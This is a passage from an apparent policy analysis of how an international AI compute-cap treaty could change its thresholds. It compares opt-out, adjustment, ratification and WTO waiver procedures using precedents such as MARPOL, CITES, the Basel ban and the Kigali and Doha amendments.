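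Without an objection, the steps take at most about a year. Russia's objection lengthened the process to 600 days, but the new rules still bound Russia. The objection also gave both sides time to negotiate, and each got its chemicals onto the list. As with the ozone adjustments, the conference never had to vote, so it is unclear how much the two-thirds rule helped.

Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, changes to most technical annexes can follow the quick procedure only if they are administrative or technical, which invites disputes over which changes qualify. But every change to the lists of chemicals follows this procedure, so no party can argue that adding a new nerve agent is too political for it. An AI treaty could apply this procedure to every change to its threshold annex, within an agreed range.

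The convention's ban also extends beyond its lists. It already covered any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, including Novichoks, so listing them mainly added declarations, limits on quantities and inspections. This made the change easier to accept than a lower compute cap would be. A closer AI equivalent would be a treaty that bans dangerous training in general terms and uses a threshold to decide which runs a government must report.

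### Shipping's net-zero framework, 2025–2026

The opt-out procedure works well when most governments have no strong view. The IMO's net-zero framework, which powerful governments want to stop, has tested the procedure. The framework would limit a ship's greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy used. Operators of ships above the limit would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund for cleaner shipping. These rules would form a new chapter of MARPOL's Annex VI, which covers air pollution.

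In April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the draft by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. The United States did not attend. The committee was to adopt the framework at an extraordinary session in October, and it would then enter into force by tacit acceptance late in 2027, according to *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) by BIMCO, an association of shipowners. BIMCO describes the timetable as leaving no room for delay, because ships were to start measuring their emissions under the new rules on 1 January 2028.

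On 15 October, the second day of the session, the United States proposed requiring governments to accept the framework expressly. It had already threatened supporters with port levies, visa restrictions and tariffs, as Wittels (2025) reported in *Washington Moves to Weaken IMO Climate Plan with Last-Minute Rule Change*. MARPOL allows the committee to choose express acceptance when it adopts a change to an annex. The change then takes effect six months after two thirds of the parties, with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, have accepted it. It applies only to parties that have accepted it.

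In the hypothetical AI treaty, the choice between tacit and express acceptance could matter more than the vote on the cap. Suppose 30 of the 60 parties accept the new figure in writing, five object and 25 never reply. Under tacit acceptance, the figure binds 55 parties, unless the five objectors have enough computing capacity to block it. It binds none under express acceptance, which requires two thirds of the parties, or 40, to accept.

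According to Little Bunker (2025), just over 20 governments, including Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran, supported the American proposal, and a larger group opposed it. Denmark's negotiator called express acceptance "time consuming and inefficient". A drafting group prepared a text with both options, according to LISCR's *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025), but the committee never chose between them. On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 29 states abstaining or absent, according to King & Spalding's *Impacts of postponed IMO vote on global carbon pricing rules on shipping*.

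Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships, reports that the dispute over acceptance made the divide between delegates clear. But the procedure does not explain the outcome by itself. BIMCO also mentions doubts about whether MARPOL could be used to collect money, though the IMO's legal staff had advised that it could if the parties so decided. MARPOL requires a change to an annex to relate to the annex's substance, and a fund that collects vast sums differs greatly from the usual rules on engines and fuel.

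In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). At the spring session, 59 countries supported it as the basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it, according to a University College London count in Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. If all 110 had split the same way in a vote on adoption, the framework would have received 54 percent, short of two thirds.

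Even if the vote had succeeded, the framework might not have entered into force. Annex VI has a little over 100 parties, so about 36 objections would trigger the collective veto. Tacit acceptance gets around slow paperwork, but if most of the 51 governments are parties to the annex and were prepared to object in writing, they could still have blocked the framework.

The same spring session adopted several less controversial changes to Annex VI, including an emission control area in the north-east Atlantic. Türk Loydu's *IMO Marine Environment Protection Committee MEPC 84 Key Regulatory Outcomes* (2026) gives 1 September 2027 as the date they are expected to enter into force, 16 months after the session ended. Some had been on the October 2025 agenda with the framework, and the adjournment delayed them too. An AI conference should therefore vote on a disputed cap separately from routine corrections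 to the counting rules.

The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and did not adopt the framework. According to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026), it had reserved the last day for resuming the adjourned session but used it to continue the regular meeting. Several delegations now argued that any system of mandatory contributions falls outside Annex VI.

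Instead, the committee approved an outline for further negotiation. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the outline as weaker than the framework. It replaces the two levels of emission targets with a single level that would later split in two, but does not specify the new targets or the date of the split. Shipping companies could also meet their obligations by investing in cleaner shipping, possibly at a profit. The talks continue in April 2027, and the measures would start in 2029 at the earliest. The approval gives no government a new legal duty, although according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026), the European Commission spoke of an agreement on measures to cut emissions.

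AI negotiators could avoid part of this dispute by fixing the acceptance procedure in the treaty. MARPOL lets the meeting that adopts a change choose the procedure, so opponents who lack the votes to reject the change can still try to make it harder to bring into force. The framework's fixed calendar dates made this tactic more effective, because express acceptance could have delayed the rules past the dates when ships were supposed to start following them. A new cap should instead apply a set number of days after notification.

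### When a country with large data centres opts out

Suppose the AI conference lowers the cap from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP by 45 votes to 5, and all five opponents object in time. As in the earlier voting example, they are among the eight parties that host large data centres and have 60 percent of the parties' AI computing capacity. The result depends on which treaty the drafters copied.

| Model for the clause | What happens | Parties that 10^24 binds |
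|---|---|---|
| MARPOL, with computing capacity in place of tonnage | The five have more than half of the capacity, so their objections stop the change | None |
| CITES | The five are exempt | 55 |
| Stockholm Convention, if 12 other parties chose to opt in | The five are exempt, and the 12 wait until they ratify | 43 at first |
| Whaling convention | The other three hosts see the objections and follow within the extra time | 52, none with large data centres |
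| Chemical Weapons Convention | The matter returns to the conference, which votes 45 to 5 again | 60 |

Under the CITES version, the new cap binds 55 parties and five keep the old one. A company in one of the 55 can therefore rent chips in one of the five and train a model there with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which the old cap allows. With 10,000 H100s at the speed used earlier, the run takes about six days. By MIRI's estimate of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, it costs around five million dollars, so even if the foreign data centre charged 20 percent more, avoiding the new cap would cost only about a million. A model with 200 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes, which the company could download in under an hour over an ordinary business connection of one gigabit a second.

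Exemptions usually do less damage to a listed species. When the CITES parties banned international trade in ivory in 1989, several southern African countries entered reservations, but they still needed foreign buyers, and the largest markets had closed. Trade between the countries that had accepted the ban also remained prohibited. Likewise, Norway kills minke whales in the North Atlantic under its objection to the whaling moratorium, but the moratorium still protects whales from the governments it binds.

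A cap on dangerous models may not offer the partial protection that a whaling limit does when some states are exempt. If the cap is meant to prevent a certain kind of model from existing anywhere, one training run in an exempt country defeats it. Anyone who obtains a copy of the model can then make more.

The contrast is weaker if the aim is to reduce the number of dangerous runs. Suppose companies would carry out 40 runs between the two caps, each with a 1 percent chance (an invented figure) of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 33 percent. If only the ten runs already planned in the exempt countries go ahead, that chance falls to about 10 percent, so the cap is still very useful. If the other 30 runs move there too, the chance stays at 33 percent. The harm from an exemption therefore depends heavily on whether companies can move their training.

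A country's reservation may be enough to wipe out a species that lives only there. Countries with reservations can also trade with one another, as Norway and Iceland did when they sold whale meat to Japan. But if one country opts out of an AI duty such as reporting large runs, the reports from the others may still be useful.

### Can a treaty limit the damage from objections?

The simplest way to keep companies from moving to an exempt state is to allow no individual exemptions, as under the Montreal Protocol's adjustment clause or Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention. This works only as long as objectors stay in the treaty. Japan left the whaling convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, while Norway, protected by its objection, remains a member. A state that opts out of a 10^24 threshold but stays in the treaty still has to keep its companies below 10^25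 and accept inspections, whereas a state that leaves does not.

Whether the risk of withdrawal is acceptable depends on what the objector wants. A government that dislikes one figure but values the limits on its rivals will probably stay and comply, while one that thinks the whole treaty is holding back its companies may use the change as an excuse to leave. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an outvoted party can leave before a change takes effect, because withdrawal requires only 90 days' notice and changes usually take effect after 180 days.

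A collective veto like MARPOL's prevents a different failure, in which most parties obey a low cap while nearly all the training moves elsewhere. If parties with half of all computing capacity can block a cap by objecting, the five hosts can stop it together, but two hosts with a combined 30 percent cannot. Drafters could set a stricter condition, such as letting a cap take effect only if it binds parties with 80 percent of capacity. A single host with 25 percent could then block the cap by opting out. That comes close to giving each of the largest AI powers a veto, and they might not join without one.

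Computing capacity is also much harder to measure than shipping. Ships have registered tonnages, but governments may keep the number of AI chips in military or intelligence facilities secret. Parties to a treaty that allocates votes by capacity would therefore need to agree on a count before any state objects.

Reciprocal release would let other parties out of the new cap when a major host objects. The whaling convention's second objection period is similar. Release is fair to the three remaining hosts, which would otherwise restrict their own companies to the benefit of foreign competitors. It may also discourage a country with a narrow lead from objecting, because its rivals could then train larger models too. But a country that is behind, or that wants no limits for anyone, would get what it wanted by objecting. If the treaty uses this remedy, the release should be no broader than the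 objector's exemption, so that 10^25 still applies to everyone, and it should end when the objection does.

MARPOL makes opting out of a change less attractive. A party that refuses a change counts as a non-party for that change, and Article 5(4) requires the other parties to give non-parties' ships "no more favourable treatment". A shipowner gains little from a flag state's objection if the ports at both ends of the route apply the new rule. Parties to an AI agreement could similarly refuse to let companies sell or run models that exceed the cap, wherever they were trained. This would be harder to enforce than a rule about a ship's fuel or engine, because an inspector cannot tell from a finished model how many operations were used to train it. Inspectors would need records from the data centre in the exempt country, which might not provide them.

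It would be easier to regulate the developer. MARPOL requires each government to punish violations by ships under its flag "wherever the violation occurs". A party to an AI treaty could likewise forbid its companies from training models with more than 10^24 FLOP anywhere, including through subsidiaries or on rented chips. This would stop the company in the earlier example, unless it moved its headquarters. Shipowners have long made a similar move by registering ships in Panama or Liberia, both of which opposed the net-zero framework in 2026. Moving a laboratory with hundreds of researchers is harder than re-registering a ship, but a new company could start in the exempt country.

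The parties could also stop exporting advanced chips to an objector. This would not legally bind the objector. Scott explains that the legal duty in environmental trade bans falls on the parties that must refuse to trade, and the same would apply here. The Montreal Protocol bans trade in controlled chemicals with non-parties, and the Chemical Weapons Convention limits transfers of listed chemicals to them. An AI treaty would have to extend the rule to parties that have opted out of a particular cap. A chip ban would hurt an objector that hosts data centres and imports its chips, but not immediately, because the chips already installed would keep working.

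The effect of trade pressure depends on who applies it. After Japan objected to the whaling moratorium, the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds, and Japan agreed to withdraw the objection. Japan then issued permits for research whaling, which led to the 2014 judgment. At the IMO, the United States used similar threats against governments that supported a new rule. If the state objecting to a compute cap has the world's largest economy or makes most of the chips, a trade dispute may hurt the other parties more than the objector.

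The Chemical Weapons Convention is therefore a better model than CITES for a prohibition on training. If a state objected to a new cap, the conference could review it within 30 days and then, by special majority, make it binding on every party, provided the cap fell within a range set in advance. The 90-day second objection period in the whaling convention would be too slow. If the main hosts insist on a right to opt out, the treaty should at least keep the old cap and inspections in force for them and forbid developers from other parties to train there above the new cap. An ordinary opt-out is easier to defend for reporting duties, because a missing report from one country does less harm than a training run that no other party can stop.

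## Amending the treaty by ratification

If an AI treaty has neither an adjustment clause nor an opt-out procedure, its parties would ordinarily have to amend it to lower the cap, and the lower cap would bind only the parties that accept it. Most governments have to take an amendment through the same domestic steps as a new treaty. In the three cases compared below, the amendments took between 2 and 24 years to enter into force, and the rule on how many ratifications each needed explains much of the difference.

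### The default rules

Articles 39 to 41 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* apply to amendments when a treaty has no rules of its own. Article 39 requires an agreement between the parties. Under Article 40, anyone who proposes an amendment for all parties must notify all of them, and each may take part in deciding how to respond to the proposal and in negotiating the text. The 45 supporters of a lower AI cap therefore could not draft an amendment for all 60 parties without inviting the other 15 to take part.

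Most environmental treaties have their own procedure. As Martella and Grosko's handbook *International Environmental Law* (2014) explains, the conference typically adopts an amendment by a large majority, and the amendment enters into force after a minimum number of parties have ratified it. The usual steps are:

1. A party proposes a text, and the secretariat sends it to the others, often six months before the meeting.
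2. The conference adopts the text.
3. Each government that accepts the change deposits a document of ratification or acceptance with the depositary.
4. Once enough parties have done this, often three quarters, a waiting period of about 90 days begins. The amendment then enters into force for the parties that have accepted it.
5. Any party that accepts later goes through a similar waiting period.

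A party that does not ratify an amendment stays bound by the old text, because it never agreed to let the others change its obligations. A treaty can provide otherwise. An amendment to the UN Charter binds every member once two thirds of them, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it. Under an unusual rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, an amendment to its articles binds all parties, including those that abstained or were absent, if no party voted against it and every party that voted for it has ratified it.

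### One treaty with two caps

Suppose states A, B and C are parties to a treaty with a cap of 10^25 FLOP. A and B ratify an amendment that lowers the cap to 10^24, and C does not. Under Articles 30 and 40 of the Vienna Convention, any two parties owe each other the duties in the latest text both have accepted.

| Between | Cap |
|---|---|
| A and B | 10^24 FLOP |
| A and C | 10^25 FLOP |
| B and C | 10^25 FLOP |

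If C permits a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, neither A nor B can claim a breach. If A permits the same run, only B can claim one. A therefore has to apply the lower cap to all its data centres, because permitting a larger run at any of them would breach its obligation to B. If a state D joins after the amendment has entered into force, its cap is normally 10^24 FLOP in relation to A and B and 10^25 FLOP in relation to C.

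The result is different if the amendment raises the cap to 10^26 and, again, A and B ratify it but C does not. A and B still owe C compliance with the old limit of 10^25, so C can claim a breach if A permits a run of 5 × 10^25. A few willing states can start using a stricter cap among themselves, but a looser cap is of little use until every party has accepted it.

Under Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, some of the parties may modify a treaty between themselves if the treaty allows it. If the treaty is silent, they may do so only if the change leaves the other parties' rights and duties intact and is compatible with the treaty's purpose. Two AI powers could therefore promise each other to stay below 10^24 FLOP, after notifying the other parties, but could not release each other from the treaty's cap of 10^25 FLOP.

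The number of versions of a treaty grows with several amendments. Gehring reports that in November 2004, the four amendments to the Montreal Protocol were in force for 175, 164, 121 and 84 of its 188 parties. Since a party may not accept a later amendment without the earlier ones, there were five versions. Thirteen parties had the original text only, 11 had one amendment, 43 had two, 37 had three and 84 had all four. It took until the mid-2010s for the remaining parties to accept all four.

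Governments sometimes end such a situation by abandoning the old treaty. Gehring's example is the international fund that compensates victims of tanker oil spills. In 1992 key members created a new fund with revised rules, then withdrew from the old one to force reluctant members to follow. This works if a treaty gives members something outsiders cannot get, such as compensation. An AI treaty might offer members access to chips, but its main benefit would be a lower risk of disaster, which outsiders would enjoy too. A reluctant state might let the old treaty lapse without joining the new one, and so be left with no cap.

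### Kigali, Doha and the Basel ban

The Kigali Amendment added HFCs, coolants that warm the climate but do not damage the ozone layer, to the Montreal Protocol. The Doha Amendment gave the Kyoto Protocol a second set of emission targets, for 2013 to 2020. The Ban Amendment added a ban on hazardous waste exports to the Basel Convention, after the conference had first tried to impose the ban by decision.

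| Amendment | Adopted | Acceptances needed | In force | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kigali | 15 October 2016 | 20 | 1 January 2019 | The parties had chosen the start date in advance |
| Doha | 8 December 2012 | 144 | 31 December 2020 | Most of the acceptances had to come from countries without targets |
| Basel ban | 22 September 1995 | 66, but 120 by the UN's count in 2004 | 5 December 2019 | Slow ratification, and a dispute over the number needed |

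The Kigali Amendment met its ratification condition on 17 November 2017, only 13 months after adoption, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2017). The remaining time before it took effect was a planned wait. The low number of ratifications required followed the example of an earlier ozone amendment, agreed in London in 1990. Gehring explains that the normal rule would have required 38 ratifications for the London amendment, but the parties set the number at 20 in its text.

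An amendment that needs few ratifications enters into force quickly, but not necessarily for the states that matter most. The Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025) lists 65 ratifications by the end of 2018. Germany, Japan and Canada had ratified by then, as had Tuvalu and Palau, but China and India did so only in 2021 and the United States in October 2022. InforMEA's *The Kigali Amendment (2016)*, a page in a UN database of environmental treaties, now lists 173 ratifications. Restrictions on trade in HFCs with states outside the amendment begin in 2033, provided 70 parties have ratified, which gives those states a reason to join.

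The Doha Amendment had the opposite problem. It needed acceptance from three quarters of the Kyoto Protocol's parties, which the UNFCCC, the UN climate secretariat, calculates as 144 without counting the European Union. The United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2013) lists targets for only 37 countries besides the EU. Even if all 37 had accepted immediately, another 107 acceptances would have had to come from countries with no target under the amendment. Those governments had little reason either to oppose it or to find parliamentary time for it.

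After almost five years, 80 parties had accepted the Doha Amendment, according to IISD's *Doha Amendment Reaches 80 Ratifications* (2017). Nigeria supplied the 144th acceptance on 2 October 2020, hours before the deadline for it to enter into force that year, as Climate Home News reported in *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020). The amendment entered into force on the last day of the period it covered. Albania accepted three weeks after Nigeria, and a United Nations notice gives 20 January 2021, after that period had ended, as the date the amendment took effect for Albania.

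The amendment still had a legal use. Each target covered a country's total emissions over eight years, so officials could add up the emissions afterwards. IISD (2020) reported that entry into force let the protocol's compliance committee carry out its full legal role. A cap on training runs does not work this way, because an amendment that takes effect in the eighth year cannot undo a dangerous model that a company finished in the third.

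### How the Basel parties counted to three quarters

Under Article 17(5) of the Basel Convention, amendments need ratification by at least three quarters of the parties "who accepted them". Read literally, this is circular, because acceptance is what the depositary is trying to count. The phrase could mean the parties that approved the text at the 1995 conference, or all parties.

The secretariat asked the UN's Office of Legal Affairs how many ratifications the ban needed. The replies are on the Basel Convention website. In March 2004 the lawyers used their usual method, counting the current parties. There were 159, so the ban needed 120 ratifications, and the depositary would have to recalculate that number each time another state joined. Two months later the lawyers explained that they had found no help in either the treaty's wording or its negotiating record.

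In 2007 they added that the parties could overrule them by formally agreeing on another reading, which the depositary would then follow. They also suggested that a simple-majority decision would count toward the interpretation. The 2014 whaling judgment makes that doubtful, but the Basel parties avoided the problem by settling the matter by consensus.

The parties' 2011 decision, quoted in the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of the Ban Amendment*, based the threshold on the countries that were parties when the amendment was adopted. Basel Action Network's *Ban Ratification Deposit Box*, a page by a group that campaigned for the ban, counts 87 parties at that time, so 66 of them had to ratify. Croatia's ratification met the threshold in 2019. It counted because Croatia had joined the convention in 1994, whereas a ratification by Angola, which joined in 2017, would not have counted.

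The conference decision therefore determined when the ban became binding. The convention now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*, so three quarters is 144. InforMEA lists only 104 parties to the ban, so by the UN lawyers' method it would still not be in force. But the decision did not change which states the ban binds. It noted that no party had to ratify the ban, and the Basel Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment* confirms that a developed country that has not accepted the ban has no duty under it to stop its exports.

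The counting dispute explains only part of the 24 years. When Basel Action Network posted its count after the 2011 decision, just 51 of the 66 had ratified, so many governments were also slow or unwilling. Changes to the convention's annexes take effect much faster because they follow an opt-out procedure. One set took effect six months after the depositary circulated it in July 2024. Canada, Israel and New Zealand opted out, according to the United Nations' *Entry into force of amendments to Annexes II, VIII and IX* (2025).

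Drafters of an AI treaty can avoid the Basel dispute by requiring ratification by, for example, "three quarters of the states that were parties on the date of adoption". This is somewhat unfair to newer members, whose ratifications do not count toward the total. But it gives governments a fixed target, which matters if membership is growing quickly.

### The case for requiring ratification

The best argument for ratification is that it leaves little doubt about consent, so no court has to decide what a delegation meant by staying silent at a meeting. To accept the Basel ban, a state needs a document that expresses an unambiguous intention to be bound, signed by its head of state, head of government or foreign minister, or by someone with full powers from one of them. The document takes effect when the government deposits it in New York.

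Ratification also gives legislators time to ask who will pay for a new rule and whether competitors have accepted it. The US Senate approved the Kigali Amendment by 69 votes to 27 in September 2022, almost six years after its adoption. The vote came late, but it gave the commitment support from both parties. A compute cap approved with similar support would be harder for the next administration to dismiss as imposed by foreign diplomats.

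An adjustment clause usually lets a conference loosen a cap as well as tighten it. If the conference can lower a cap from 10^25 to 10^24 by a three-quarters vote, it can raise it again by the same vote, perhaps after AI companies have persuaded their governments that the limit is costing them too much. Under the default rules, a single party that refuses to ratify can hold the others to the stricter figure. This protection weakens over time, however, because a fixed cap allows more capable models every year as algorithms improve.

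Drafters could combine the two procedures by letting the conference lower the cap within a range but requiring an amendment to raise it above the original figure. Safety advocates would probably like this more than governments with large AI industries would. If the cap were far too strict, for example because it blocked useful medical models, the parties might need years to correct it.

### The case against

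The Doha Amendment stalled without serious opposition, and an AI treaty with the same ratification rule could too. If the treaty had 60 parties, 45 would have to ratify. If only eight of the 60 hosted large data centres, at least 37 ratifications would have to come from countries the cap hardly affected. Requiring 20 ratifications, as the Kigali Amendment did, would solve this, but the cap could then bind only 20 countries, none with large data centres.

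A better condition would be 20 ratifications, including at least six from the eight hosts. It would also deal with the fear of moving first, since a host that ratified early would not have to restrict its companies until five others had ratified. But any three hosts could keep the amendment from entering into force. If the treaty required all eight to ratify, a single host could block the amendment, and the same weakness has kept the nuclear test ban treaty out of force.

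Critics can also question how much domestic scrutiny adds. A legislature can usually only accept or reject an amendment, because the wording is already final, and few legislators can judge whether 10^24 FLOP is a better figure than 3 × 10^24. For a purely technical correction, the delay may add very little democratic control. The argument is much less convincing for a new prohibition, because legislators can decide whether they want one without understanding FLOP.

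### Applying an amendment before it is in force

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention, states can apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, if the treaty allows this or the negotiating states agree to it some other way. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September 2013, it declared that it would apply the convention provisionally during the 30-day wait before entry into force. Inspectors reached Damascus on 1 October, two weeks before the wait ended.

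The Kigali text, republished by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, allows a party to apply the HFC limits before the amendment binds it. Spain declared in January 2022 that it would do so and completed its acceptance in June 2023. An AI amendment could contain the same clause, which would let a government that favours the new cap accept an international duty while its parliament is still considering the text.

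At Doha, the conference also recognised that parties could apply the new targets provisionally. Parties that did not were to carry out the targets from 1 January 2013 "in a manner consistent with their national legislation or domestic processes". This arrangement kept the climate regime running for eight years, but the wording is weak for a legal obligation because a government could cite its own law as a reason to do less. To encourage formal acceptance, the conference allowed a country to count carbon credits from projects in developing countries toward its new target only once the amendment was in force for it.

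Provisional application can have serious legal consequences. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, and applied it provisionally but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators relied on that provisional application when they ordered Russia to pay more than 50 billion dollars to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Partly for this reason, some governments hesitate to apply treaties provisionally. Some constitutions also restrict the practice because it lets ministers take on duties that parliament has not approved.

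Provisional application is also easy to end. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, a government only has to notify the others that it does not intend to become a party. A host country could apply a cap of 10^24 until one of its companies was ready for a larger run, then give notice. The amendment could require six months' notice to prevent this, but states that object to the amendment would never have to apply it provisionally.

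### Which parts of an AI treaty need ratification

Ratification suits changes that a government could not have foreseen when it joined, while a simpler procedure is enough for changes whose limits its legislature has already seen. For the hypothetical AI treaty, changes might be divided between the two procedures as follows.

| Part of the treaty | Procedure for changing it |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the treaty | Amendment |
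| Prohibited activities, such as a new ban on research into better algorithms | Amendment |
| Range within which the conference may move the cap | Amendment |
| Voting rules, amendment rules and the right to withdraw | Amendment that binds either all parties or none |
| The cap within that range, with its counting rules | Binding conference decision |
| Version and conditions of a safety test | Binding conference decision |
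| Reporting forms and technical formats | Annex with an opt-out procedure |

Changes to the range should require ratification because the conference could otherwise vote to expand its own power. A floor of 10^23 FLOP would not protect anyone if the conference could lower it to 10^21 by decision.

Amendments to voting rules need a special clause because two versions of a rule cannot govern the same vote. Suppose 45 parties accept an amendment that reduces the majority for changing the cap from three quarters to two thirds, and 15 keep the old rule. A proposal that then receives 42 of 60 votes, or 70 percent, would pass under the new rule and fail under the old one. The treaty should therefore let such an amendment take effect for everyone once a large majority has ratified it, as the UN Charter does, and allow the others to withdraw. The World Trade Organization likewise has separate rules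 for amendments that bind all members and those that bind only the members that accept them.

Even institutional amendments can take decades to enter into force. In 1983 the parties to CITES adopted one that would let the European Community join, and it entered into force only in 2013. An AI treaty's drafters should therefore get the voting rules right at the start, because if those rules prevent the conference from changing its cap, amending them may take decades.

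## How trade agreements change their rules

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has separate procedures for amending, interpreting and waiving a rule. All 166 members sit in the Ministerial Conference, which meets at least every two years, and in the General Council, which acts for the conference between meetings. An AI treaty could copy any of these procedures, but few would let its conference impose a stricter limit on a party that objects.

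### Amendments, interpretations and waivers

Articles IX and X of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* set out how the WTO changes its rules. The required majorities are shares of the whole membership, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote.

| Procedure | Support needed | Members affected |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment that alters rights and obligations | Acceptance by two thirds (111 of 166) | Those that accept it |
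| Amendment that does not alter them | Acceptance by two thirds | All |
| Amendment of the voting and amendment rules, tariff commitments or the duty to treat trading partners equally | Acceptance by all 166 | All |
| Amendment of the rules on settling disputes | Consensus at the conference, with no later acceptance | All |
| Authoritative interpretation | Three quarters (125 of 166) | All |
| Waiver | Three quarters | The members it releases, until it ends |

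For most amendments, the conference first has 90 days to reach consensus on sending the text to governments for acceptance. If it fails, two thirds of the members can vote to send it anyway. A new prohibition clearly alters members' obligations, but other changes are harder to classify. If it is unclear whether an amendment alters obligations, it binds only the members that accept it, unless three quarters of the membership decide otherwise.

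Three quarters of WTO members can also decide that a member which refuses an important amendment may stay only with the conference's consent. They have apparently never done so. In the hypothetical AI treaty, such a rule would let the 45 supporters of a 10^24 cap tell the five objectors to accept it or risk having to leave. The threat would be weak against countries with large data centres, because the majority would need them in the treaty more than it needed their agreement on the cap.

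WTO members regularly review each other's trade policies, and the conference can change the intervals between reviews by decision alone. The intervals were originally two, four or six years, depending on a member's share of world trade. In 2017 the General Council lengthened them to three, five and seven years, and no parliament had to ratify the change. An AI treaty could use the same procedure for the dates of national reports.

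An authoritative interpretation is faster than an amendment but has a narrower purpose. If it concerns one of the main trade agreements, the council that oversees that agreement must first recommend it. Members also may not use interpretations to undermine the rules on amendment. In *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, Naidu (2026) of the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, applies this limit to current proposals to weaken the consensus rule. She argues that an interpretation that in substance rewrote the rule could be challenged as a disguised amendment.

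Even a legitimate interpretation can remove much of a rule's effect. The United States wants WTO members to agree that each government may decide for itself when the national security exceptions apply. WTO panels have held since 2019 that they can review such claims, but under the American proposal panels could only record them. Naidu regards the proposed interpretation as a proper use of the power to interpret. If an AI treaty exempted training runs that are "necessary for national security" and three quarters of the parties adopted a similar interpretation, any government could exempt its largest developer, even though the treaty's text would still set the cap at 10^25 FLOP.

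A group of WTO members can make its own agreement, but adding it to the WTO's rules requires consensus, with no vote as a fallback. In 2025, members twice failed to reach consensus on adding an agreement on electronic commerce. Its 66 participants went ahead anyway and use WTO facilities under interim arrangements, which Naidu considers legally uncertain. Twenty parties to an AI treaty could likewise agree on a lower cap among themselves, so the treaty should state in advance whether its inspectors may check compliance with such a cap.

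### The medicines waiver and the amendment that replaced it

A waiver releases members from an obligation in exceptional circumstances. It must specify its conditions and end date, and if it lasts more than a year, the conference reviews it annually. The Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals tribunal, confirmed in a 2008 dispute over European banana tariffs that a waiver cannot create new duties.

The best-known waiver concerns medicines. Under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, a government may issue a compulsory licence, which lets a company make a patented medicine without the patent owner's consent. But Article 31(f) required the company to produce mainly for its home market. A poor country with no drug factories therefore gained little from this right, because no local company could make the medicine and foreign companies producing under compulsory licences could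 not freely export it.

Ministers recognised the problem at Doha in November 2001 and asked for a solution by the end of 2002. On 30 August 2003, the General Council waived the restriction for medicines exported to countries that could not make their own. The importing country had to announce how much it needed. The exporter could make only that amount and had to mark it clearly. The waiver would last for each member until an amendment replaced it for that member.

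The General Council adopted that amendment on 6 December 2005, in a decision reproduced in the UK government's *Amendment of the TRIPS Agreement* (2019). The amendment put the waiver's main terms into a new Article 31*bis*. Governments were slow to accept it. Intellectual Property Watch's *The Anniversary The World Trade Organization Would Rather Forget* (2015) described a lack of interest ten years later and raised the question of why African countries had pressed so hard for the amendment. Governments may have delayed partly because the waiver already gave every member the same permission.

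Even the number of acceptances was open to dispute. When the WTO had 162 members, the amendment needed 108 acceptances. The journalist Peter Ungphakorn found a discrepancy in how the European Union was counted, since the EU is a WTO member alongside each of its member states. He warned that the EU's counting method could prevent some amendments from ever taking effect. The risk is presumably greatest when every member must accept, because leaving out the EU itself would make the total one short. An AI treaty with the EU as a party needs a rule from the start for counting the EU and its member states.

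The amendment entered into force on 23 January 2017, more than 11 years after its adoption, and only for the members that had accepted it. In 2023 Côte d'Ivoire applied the amended agreement while neighbouring Ghana applied the old one, according to Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023). This made little practical difference because the waiver still covered Ghana. The system's low use was a bigger disappointment. By 2017 the only exports under it were shipments of an HIV medicine from Canada to Rwanda, and critics blamed the complicated conditions.

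An AI treaty could use a waiver to loosen its cap. An amendment that raises the cap is of little use until every party accepts it, but a waiver would release a party from its duty to all the others at once. The waiver could be limited, for example to one year and one medical model.

Drafters could also do the reverse by writing a strict cap into the treaty and waiving part of it. For example, the treaty could prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, with a waiver allowing runs of up to 10^25 for the first three years. If renewing the waiver took 45 of the 60 votes, any 16 parties could bring the lower cap into effect by refusing. Supporters of strict limits would no longer need to win a vote or wait for ratifications. Governments with large AI industries would probably demand either a longer waiver or a higher cap in the treaty.

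### The fisheries agreement

The most recent addition to the WTO's main agreements limits subsidies for fishing. Members adopted it by consensus on 17 June 2022. It prohibits subsidies for illegal fishing, for fishing overfished stocks when no measures are in place to rebuild them, and for fishing in parts of the high seas that no regional body manages. The agreement took effect on 15 September 2025, once two thirds of members had accepted it, according to the WTO's *Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies*.

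The fisheries subsidies agreement reached that number in 39 months, much faster than the medicines amendment, but it still binds only the members that accept it. India became the 123rd member to do so on 20 July 2026, according to Ambey in *India joins WTO fisheries subsidies agreement, becomes 123rd member*. That left 43 members with no duties under the agreement.

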